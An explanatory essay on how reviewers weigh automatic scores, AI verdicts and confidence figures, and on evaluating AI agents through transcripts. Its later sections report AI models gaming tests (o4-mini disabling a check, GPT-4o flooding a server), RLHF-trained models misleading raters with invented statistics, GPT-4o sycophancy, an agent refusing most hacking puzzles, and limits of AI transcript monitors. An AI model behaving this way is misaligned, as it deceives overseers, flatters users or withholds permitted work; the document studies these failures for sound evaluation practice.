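When reviewers see a score beside each output, their judgements tend to move towards it. This helps when the score is better than their own judgement. But people often follow a score when it is wrong, and they can end up less accurate than the score alone. They can learn to discount a misleading score if somebody keeps telling them when it was wrong, but this seldom happens in a review. If the score and the reviewer's impression are both useful, it is probably best to record them separately and combine them by a fixed rule.

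A score for each output can vary from one output to the next, unlike the stated accuracy of a whole system, so it could help a reviewer decide which outputs need a closer look.

### Two ways to score an agent's behaviour

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two outputs. Software uses these choices to estimate what people value, which requires an assumption about how people choose. If the assumption is wrong, the system is trained on a wrong estimate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumption instead of changing the assumption.

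Their participants learned a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. Most moves lose a point or two, and each coin earns one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and said which showed better behaviour.

One way to score a path is by its partial return, the sum of the rewards along it. Another is by its regret, how far the path falls short of the best the van could have done, counting what it can still gain afterwards. Suppose the van starts on a straight road five moves from the destination, each move loses the van one point, and each coin can be collected once. The best possible total is 50 − 5, or 45.

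| | Three moves towards the destination | Three moves away from it, collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Moves still needed | 2 | 8 |
| Best total still possible | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 | −1 + 50 − 8 = 41 |
| Regret | 45 − 45 = 0 | 45 − 41 = 4 |

The second path has the higher partial return, but the first has the lower regret. When luck affects the outcome, partial return measures the result, whereas regret measures the quality of the decision that led to it. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a mistake either way.

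In the main experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. The first two groups used the numbers without being told to. In later experiments, people were taught to calculate one of the numbers, or only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched each measure.

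| What the researchers did | Measure | Matching choices in the control group | Matching choices in the influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
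| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first two rows may exaggerate the effect of the display, because the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. Pairs in which one path ended early at the destination or the sheep made up about 46% of the judgements by people who saw partial returns and 41% by those who saw regret, but only 21% in the control group. Many of these pairs were easy, and the researchers had removed anyone who ever preferred a path that ended at the sheep to one that didn't. If the percentages cover all the pairs, as they seem to, the different mixture could explain more than half of each gain.

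The later experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs, but they had only nine or ten people per group. They also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or attention, including 33 of the 60 who got the different questions. In another version, where tunnels sent the van to random places, changing the question didn't significantly move choices towards the intended measure.

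### Following a number and judging well

People who agree more with a displayed number haven't necessarily judged better. In the example above, someone who relied on partial return would choose the path with the coins, while someone who relied on regret would choose the other path. Both would agree perfectly with the number they saw, but only the second would be right if the aim is to finish with the most points.

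Some participants also followed a number they had doubts about. After the training, participants rated how often they agreed that the path with the better number was the better path, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, yet their choices matched the two measures equally often. By then they were judging which path had the better number, so their answers no longer showed which path they preferred.

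Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the usefulness of the choices without relying on agreement, by training agents on them and measuring how well the agents played. Agents usually did better when the choices came from people influenced towards the measure that the software assumed. But agents did comparatively poorly when they learned from people the researchers had taught to use partial return.

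This is probably because most of the paths had the same number of moves. Adding a point to the reward for every move raises the totals of two such paths equally, so you can't tell from the choices whether a move loses points or earns them. An agent that learns that moving earns points may never finish the game. The agents improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

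The numbers shown in the main experiment were the game's true rewards. A reviewer of web pages sees only an estimate of quality, and the company may want the reviewer to check that estimate. Suppose an automatic score and a reviewer each classify 80% of pages correctly as good or bad, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 64% of pages and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the reviewer copies the score, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time.

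### An AI verdict on each result

Surgeons sometimes navigate by matching X-ray images from the operating room to an earlier three-dimensional scan. Software does this matching, called registration, and somebody has to check it because a small misalignment can put an implant in the wrong place. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) asked five people with engineering backgrounds to accept or reject registrations of the pelvis. The correct answer was to accept those with an average error below 2 millimetres.

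Each person did 12 checks alone, 12 with an AI's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation. The explanation included whether the AI was certain and a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the verdict. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the AI had rightly accepted, rightly rejected, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected a registration. They weighted the results by how common each kind of case was in the full set.

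| Who decided | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and explanation | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |

People usually did well when the AI was right, but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations helped a little with some of the AI's errors and made people trust it more, but they didn't raise overall accuracy. The AI's most common error was to accept a bad registration (18.8% of all cases), which is the error a human check should catch.

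With five participants, the exact percentages mean little. If each set of 12 was evenly balanced, each kind of case got only 15 judgements per condition. Bad registrations that the AI rightly rejected made up 53.4% of the full set, so one different answer about them would change the weighted accuracy by 3.6 points. That is more than the difference in accuracy with and without an explanation.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for the AI that checked web pages. About 72% of the registrations in the full set were bad, so someone who rejected all of them without looking would have been more accurate than the participants were in any condition.

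### Can people learn what a confidence score is worth?

A verdict alone doesn't show reviewers which cases to check most carefully, but a confidence score, the AI's estimate of the chance that it is right, might. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether Americans in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer, got information about the AI's answer, and then chose which of the two to use.

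Without confidence scores, people chose the AI's answer about equally often whether it was confident or not. With scores, they relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were no more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and even when the AI was unsure, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

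A confidence score can also mislead, since many AI systems are overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn to correct for this. Participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching the animation could not help them judge.

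The AI was right half of the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed between groups. In the overconfident version, for example, the best policy was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above about 75%. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| The AI's confidence scores | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
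|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, but they had much more trouble correcting for reversed scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people given reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

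Real confidence scores would probably be harder to learn from. The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have used them to judge 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. A reviewer of web pages can look for faults directly, but usually nobody tells them afterwards whether they or the score was right. A company could provide some of this feedback by starting reviewers on pages with known faults.

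Calibrating scores, so that they match actual frequencies more closely, may make less difference than one would expect. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and rated each application before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration changed neither people's trust in the AI nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

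However, the uncalibrated probabilities were already fairly good. Calibration reduced their average error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. People who saw only 20 predictions could hardly have noticed the difference.

Nizri and colleagues also tried exaggerating the calibrated probabilities, because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, for example, the system would report a real 80% as 90%. People then followed the predictions more closely in their decisions, although they didn't say they trusted the AI more. This again measures agreement rather than the quality of the decisions, and the exaggerated figures would mislead anyone who took them literally.

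### Combining a number with an impression

A reviewer who knows how reliable a score is must still decide how much weight to give it. Psychologists distinguish two ways of combining evidence. In the clinical method, a person considers all the evidence and forms a judgement. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the evidence in the same way every time. The formula's inputs can include human judgements, such as an interviewer's rating.

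*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, reports that mechanical prediction almost always equalled or beat human judgement across 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

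One problem with the clinical method is that people give weight to evidence that doesn't help them predict the outcome. Suppose an automatic score has a correlation of 0.6 with how well a page works for visitors, and a reviewer's impression is unrelated to either the score or how well the page works. If the reviewer puts the score and the impression on the same scale and weights them equally, the correlation falls to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, for the combined judgement.

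But suppose the impression has a correlation of 0.4 with how well the page works and is still unrelated to the score. Equal weights would then give a correlation of (0.6 + 0.4)/√2, or 0.71, and the best possible weights would raise this only to 0.72. So a simple average can be close to the best option if both pieces of evidence are useful, but it can make the judgement much less accurate if one of them isn't.

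Adding unhelpful information to useful information can make people's judgements worse, an effect psychologists call dilution. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had students predict other students' grades from useful background information, with or without an unstructured interview. The interviews made the predictions worse. In some interviews the answers were random, but people still formed confident impressions from them. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it did little to prevent this. People also said they would rather have a random interview than none.

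Dana and colleagues advise people who screen candidates not to use unstructured interviews at all. This doesn't imply that reviewers should stop looking at AI outputs, because an interview is only indirect evidence of future grades, whereas a menu covering the text is a real fault that a reviewer can see in the page. Interviews are a closer comparison when a reviewer looks at a few pages to predict how a generator will do on thousands of others. Someone who already has 400 scores may then give too much weight to an impression from three pages.

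### Judging outputs alone or side by side

The weight people give a number also depends on whether they have anything to compare it with. Hsee (1996) argues in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that people judging an option by itself rely on features that are easy to evaluate without a comparison.

Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other with 10,000 entries that looked new. When each person saw only one dictionary, people valued the new-looking one more on average, since most people don't know how many entries a good dictionary has. People who saw both valued the larger one more.

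Hsee (1998) found a similar reversal with dinnerware. A set of 24 intact pieces seemed better than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when people judged the sets separately. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call judging options one at a time "separate evaluation" and judging them side by side "joint evaluation", and review many other studies in which people's preferences differed between the two.

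A score of 7.4 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what other pages scored, just as the number of entries in a dictionary means little to someone who doesn't know how many other dictionaries have. Reviewers can see that a colour scheme is ugly without comparing it to others, so those who see one page at a time may give too little weight to the score and too much to the colours. The participants who compared two paths in the van game saw two numbers side by side, which may be one reason the numbers influenced them so much.

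Seeing outputs together isn't always better, though. A reviewer who compares a page that scored 7.4 with one that scored 7.1 may give too much weight to a difference that a visitor, who sees only one of the pages, wouldn't notice. It might be better to show each page alone and tell the reviewer how its score ranks, for example that it is higher than 60% of the generator's other scores.

### Facts the formula leaves out

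Defenders of human judgement reply that a person may notice a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In a famous example from Meehl himself, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, if a score doesn't reflect whether a page's contact form works, a reviewer who finds that the form sends nothing should overrule the score.

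But people who can overrule a formula may do so for much worse reasons, and even real extra information may not help them. In the income experiment, half of the participants knew that the AI hadn't used marital status, the most important fact in the data. Knowing this had no significant overall effect on how often they relied on the AI or how accurate they were. This is a weak test of the objection, because leaving out marital status reduced the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so the information was useful but far less decisive than a broken leg.

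A company could let reviewers overrule the score only for faults on a written list, such as a broken form or a leaked address. It could also ask them to report any other serious fault they find, then check a sample of these reports to decide which faults to add to the list.

### Which should come first?

Reviewers can see the score first, look at the output first, or rate the output without ever seeing the score. Each procedure has advantages, but the experiments on them have tested different things.

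| Procedure | Advantage | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before or with the output | The reviewer knows where to look | The reviewer may copy the score | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Cho and colleagues showed a number or verdict with each item and compared this with showing none |
| Output first, then score | The company keeps the reviewer's independent answer | The reviewer may drop a right answer or keep a wrong one | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used this order, as did Nizri and colleagues for loans |
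| Separate ratings and a fixed rule | The weights stay the same for every output | The rule may miss a decisive fact | Grove and colleagues found that formulas usually equalled or beat people, but in predictions about health and behaviour |

None of these experiments compared showing reviewers the score first with showing them the output first. A direct test could use pages with known faults, include some misleading scores, and randomly assign reviewers to one of the three procedures. It should measure how many faults reviewers find and how often they reject good pages, rather than how closely they agree with the score.

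Until a company has such evidence, it is probably safer to show reviewers the output before the score. The company can then record each reviewer's independent rating, which can't be recovered if the reviewer sees the score first. If the reviewer later changes the rating, the company can see how far the score moved it.

Separate ratings keep the same record and also fix the weights. For generator B, whose automatic scores average 7.1 with a standard deviation of 2, the company could use a rule like this:

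1. The reviewer rates each page from 1 to 10 without seeing its score. Suppose these ratings average 6, also with a standard deviation of 2.
2. The company expresses both figures as standard deviations from their own average. A page with a score of 8 and a rating of 4 gets (8 − 7.1)/2 = 0.45 for the score and (4 − 6)/2 = −1 for the rating.
3. It averages the two with weights chosen in advance. With equal weights, the page gets about −0.28, which is slightly below average.
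4. It rejects any page with a fault on the written list, whatever the average.

Equal weights are a reasonable start if the company knows that both measures are useful. To find out, it needs a result that depends on neither measure, such as how many visitors do what they came to the page to do. If the reviewers' ratings are unrelated to that result, the company should leave them out of the average and ask reviewers only to look for faults on the list.

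## Where do lessons from risk displays stop applying to AI outputs?

Lessons from risk displays stop applying when the score is wrong, when somebody has made or chosen the outputs to please reviewers, when reviewers can't see the faults that matter, and when they can reasonably want different things. Experiments on health risks avoid these problems, and the experimenters know the true figures. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely have figures that reliable, so they can read a display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

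### Scores that are wrong

Suppose software tests the contact forms on web pages made by an AI generator by submitting each form and checking whether the words "Thank you" appear. The test will pass a page that displays "Thank you" without sending anything, and it will fail a page that sends the message but displays "We'll be in touch". A reviewer who sees only the pass rate can't notice either mistake, whether the rate is shown as a percentage or an icon array.

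Tests of AI agents often have this problem, because an agent may take hundreds of steps while the grader checks only the result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators can't rely on such results unless they also study the transcripts, a practice they call log analysis.

Some agents pass tests by taking shortcuts. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the transcripts of its past tests for examples. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program in which an internal check sometimes failed. The model switched off the check, and the program passed its tests. In a hacking test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular security flaw to send a server into an endless loop, but it instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

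Successful shortcuts seem to have been rare on most of the benchmarks. On 498 programming tasks, o4-mini passed five with fixes that wouldn't have worked in the real program, and CAISI found no such passes from four other models. Those five passes raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point, which wouldn't matter in most comparisons, although CAISI's search may have missed some cases.

The server did stop responding, so the result counts as a success if the question is whether the agent can take a server down. But the test was supposed to measure whether it could exploit a known flaw, and this agent would probably fail against a server that blocks floods of data.

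An agent can also fail because the test is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow an airline's written policy when handling requests from simulated customers. They found flaws in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

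Each of 13 agents was scored by the share of tasks it got right on all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on the full set of tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. These averages imply that the agents got only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks right on all five attempts.

The corrected figure may be too high. The search for flaws began with tasks that the agents kept failing, and the AI judges that helped were told to skip any run graded as a success. The search would therefore have missed flaws that let bad work pass. Some of the discarded tasks may also be realistic, since real customers give ambiguous instructions too. But an earlier check by researchers at Amazon found much the same problems. Of the 24 tasks they flagged, 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

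Programming tests can be unfair in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works.

An agent can fail a task without trying to solve it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that one model often refused. A count then showed that about 30% of that model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Its pass rate therefore didn't measure how many of the puzzles it could have solved.

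Agents with similar scores can also behave very differently. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

The earlier advice to show the whole group, including the cases a numerator leaves out, still applies here. Instead of a pass rate alone, an evaluator could report how many attempts succeeded, failed, ended in a refusal or involved a flawed task. The advice to show uncertainty applies with a caveat, because a confidence interval usually covers only chance variation in which tasks the agent got and how it did on them. If half the tasks are flawed, adding more tasks of the same kind will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

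### Outputs trained to please

People's approval affects AI outputs, whereas a drug's side effects are just as common whether or not patients like the leaflet describing them. This is because developers often train AI models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't tell a right answer from one that merely sounds right, the training may reward both.

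Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes outputs harder to judge. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models using software in place of human raters, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each and access to the text. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests.

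People approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The table shows how often people made mistakes. Its first two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All mistakes, before | All mistakes, after |
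|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. One person accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and the trained model's programs were harder to read. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by eye could be fooled in the same way.

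But the training had serious problems, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The software that rated the answers wasn't given the stories, so it could rate only how convincing an argument sounded. The model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

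The three researchers repeated the second version of the story task with a newer model and the missing text restored, and the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again, the model learned little. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the human reviews.

The original experiment is good evidence that such outputs can fool people, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces them. It is most relevant to training where raters can't see what they need to judge. For example, a generator trained on ratings of screenshots would get no penalty for a contact form that sends nothing.

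Approval has also misled a developer in practice. In 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users and flatter them. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the automatic evaluations generally looked good and that the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. These testers noticed something that the scores didn't reflect, but their impressions were too vague to outweigh the good results.

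An argument for an answer can also influence reviewers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw the answers with a different kind of explanation, or with none. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards its answer. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

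| What people saw with the answer | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but hardly any more wrong ones. This result is more favourable to traces than the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Only explanations that gave arguments both for and against clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, though even that result is uncertain because the groups were so small.

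How much people liked a chart was a poor indicator of what they had learned from it, and their approval of an AI output can be an equally poor indicator of whether it is correct. A company that tests its reviewers on outputs with known faults should include subtle faults, because people who notice a missing menu may still accept an invented statistic.

### Showcases

Developers can also choose which outputs people see, as a clinic chooses patients' stories for its brochure. AI makes this selection unusually easy. A generator that builds an excellent page only once in 50 attempts will build about eight in 400, enough to fill a gallery. A developer can produce those 400 pages overnight and use software to pick the best.

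Picking pages by automatic score introduces another error. Suppose a checker passes every good page and 5% of bad ones. On an easy request, the generator succeeds half the time, so out of 1,000 attempts, 500 good pages and 25 bad ones pass, and about 5% of the passing pages are bad. On a hard request, it succeeds 1% of the time, so 10 good pages and about 50 bad ones pass, and about 83% of the passing pages are bad. The checker is equally strict in both cases, but the hard request produces about twice as many bad pages and far fewer good ones.

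*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in AI solutions to maths problems. It grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a solution that passed an automatic checker and one that failed. Human experts found that 28% of the passing solutions were wrong in the group with the fewest attempts, 35% in the next and 49% in the group with the most. A developer who shows one impressive solution should therefore say how many attempts it took, another denominator that is easy to leave out.

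Research papers contain showcases too. In computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret and create images, papers often show a new method's output next to those of its rivals. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, turned such comparisons from 109 papers into 309 questions about which output was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. In every case, the winner named in the original paper was that paper's own method or a variant of it.

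Two people with experience in computer vision answered some of the questions without seeing the method names or the papers' claims. On the 88 questions where both gave an answer other than "can't tell", they picked the paper's winner 62.5% and 68.2% of the time. Random guessing would have matched the paper about a third of the time. They agreed with each other 70.5% of the time, which is not much more often than they agreed with the papers.

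The papers therefore seem to describe their pictures fairly well. But the raters saw only comparisons that the authors chose to print, so their ratings can't show how typical the pictures are. Testing that would require every method's output on a random selection of inputs.

### Faults that reviewers can't see

A percentage contains everything a reader needs to know about the size of a risk. An AI output may have important qualities that don't show in it at all. For a web page, they might include these:

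| Quality | Can a reviewer see it on the page? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and colours | Yes | The page itself |
| Fit with the request | Only with the request alongside | The page and the request together |
| Factual truth | Not unless the reviewer knows the subject | Independent sources |
| Security | Rarely | A review of the code and attempts to break in |
| Behaviour with other inputs | Only for inputs the reviewer tries | Tests with many different inputs |

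Even visible qualities can be hard to judge automatically. Vu and colleagues gave their questions to 21 AI judges and to simpler software that rates the quality of a single image. The best AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the papers 68.6% of the time. The best image-quality score agreed 41.7% of the time and a plain measure of sharpness 36.2%, compared with 32.2% for guessing. The simpler software may do worse because it rates each picture by itself, and a sharp picture can still show an object with the wrong shape.

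The AI judges may not have been judging the named criterion either. When Vu and colleagues asked which output was better overall, the six judges they tested kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. The judges may have ignored the criterion, or the winning output may usually have been better in most respects. We can't tell which from these questions, because a rival method was never the right answer.

The judges also often changed their answers when the researchers reordered the outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same output in every order on only 64.7% of the questions, and the smallest model did so on 20.4%. A company that uses an AI judge to compare pages should therefore show it each comparison in more than one order.

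Reviewers can sometimes see a fault only by comparing the output with something else. Vu and colleagues showed their two human raters the original image or another reference on 79 questions. One rater's agreement with the papers rose from 58.2% to 64.6%, and the other's rose from 43.0% to 55.7%. The reference also helped most of the larger AI judges, but the smallest did worse with it.

When Vu and colleagues prepared the questions, they excluded claims that a picture can't support, such as claims about motion, the training data or facts from outside the figure. Only 4% of the figures they annotated fell outside their list of visible criteria. But researchers make these figures to show visible differences, so this result doesn't mean that 96% of what matters about an image generator is visible.

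Looking longer won't reveal the hidden qualities. A reviewer could study the form on one page for an hour without learning what happens when a visitor types an apostrophe in their surname. Programmers find out by testing. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests using tests that the agent can't see and that check different values, since a program that merely contains the expected answers would fail them.

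Examples, like charts, must therefore show the quantity the reader needs. For a security flaw that is never visible on the page, a count from a good automatic test is much better evidence than looking at 400 pages in a browser.

### When taste is the standard

If a designer chooses the home page with the purple background from five options, nobody can mark that choice wrong merely for disliking purple, because the designer's preference is the standard.

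People can still be mistaken about what they are choosing. The designer might reject the purple page after learning that its menu doesn't work on a phone. If new facts about the page would change the choice, better evidence could have improved it. But a designer who knows all the relevant facts and still prefers purple isn't making a mistake.

Professional standards involve both facts and taste. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes to accept into a shared program. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. Some of these changes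 didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which are factual failures. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is partly a matter of judgement.

METR made the adjustment by also giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of them, so if they approved 34% of an AI's changes, METR scores that AI at 50% of the human level. With only 47 changes, the 68% is uncertain (a 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%), and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

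It also isn't clear why the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that the original reviewers had accepted. They may have had different standards from those reviewers, or the projects' standards may have changed. They also lacked some of their usual tools. But on average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so the disagreements were probably often about small fixes.

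When taste matters, the company needs to sample people as well as outputs. Generator E's average was 0.4 points higher than F's, with a standard error of 0.14. But suppose ten reviewers gave all the scores, and people vary in how much they prefer E's style to F's, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average preference of ten people then has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32, however many pages they rate, so another ten reviewers might well have preferred F. Asking more people would reduce this error.

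An average can also hide disagreement between visitors. A page could average 6 because every visitor gives it 6, or because half give it 10 and half give it 2. A town council that needs one home page for everybody would probably prefer the page that everyone rates 6, while a band that wants devoted fans might prefer the one that divides visitors. The company has to see how the scores are spread across people, so the earlier lesson about plotting individual outcomes alongside the average still applies.

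Most of the experiments' findings about comprehension also still apply to AI outputs, since reviewers with different tastes can all misread a shortened axis or mistake a precise average for consistent quality.

### Transcripts that nobody has time to read

Relying less on scores and reading more examples quickly becomes impossible for reviewers of AI agents, because there is too much to read. Many of the 6,390 transcripts in UK AISI's study had more than 10,000 words. If each had been 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them all. CAISI calls manual review potentially "prohibitively time-consuming" and warns that reading a few transcripts may not catch rare behaviour such as cheating.

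Evaluators therefore increasingly use AI tools to pick out transcript passages for people to read. CAISI found it useful to start with AI reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases a tool misses. The tools became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and others on how to build such tools and check them against human judgement.

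The tools still make many mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues had two AI judges look for flawed airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50. People agreed that 23 of those were flawed, and found two others that GPT-5 had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were flawed, and missed one. The false alarms took people some time to check, though in this case people checked every task anyway. In a larger study, people might never have looked at the tasks the judges missed.

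Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an AI used to check other AI would itself need checking. They reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still be a useful judge. That seems right for clear-cut behaviour such as refusing a task. It is less convincing for flaws that experts also dispute, and the two human checks of the 50 airline tasks gave different results for 9 of them.

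An AI's summary of a transcript is a restatement, like a chart, rather than an example, and the reader can't tell from it what it leaves out. Summaries by people have the same weakness. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short account of the hacking study, mentions an agent that refused in 10% of its attempts, but not the one that refused in about 30%. CAISI has its AI reviewers give the message numbers behind each finding, so a person can easily check it in the transcript.

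That helps only with the transcripts the tool has flagged. To find out what it misses, people also have to read a random sample of the rest. Suppose the tool flags 200 of the 6,390 transcripts, and people read a random 100 of the others and find nothing wrong. As many as 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain a problem, which would be about 185 cases, nearly as many as the tool flagged.
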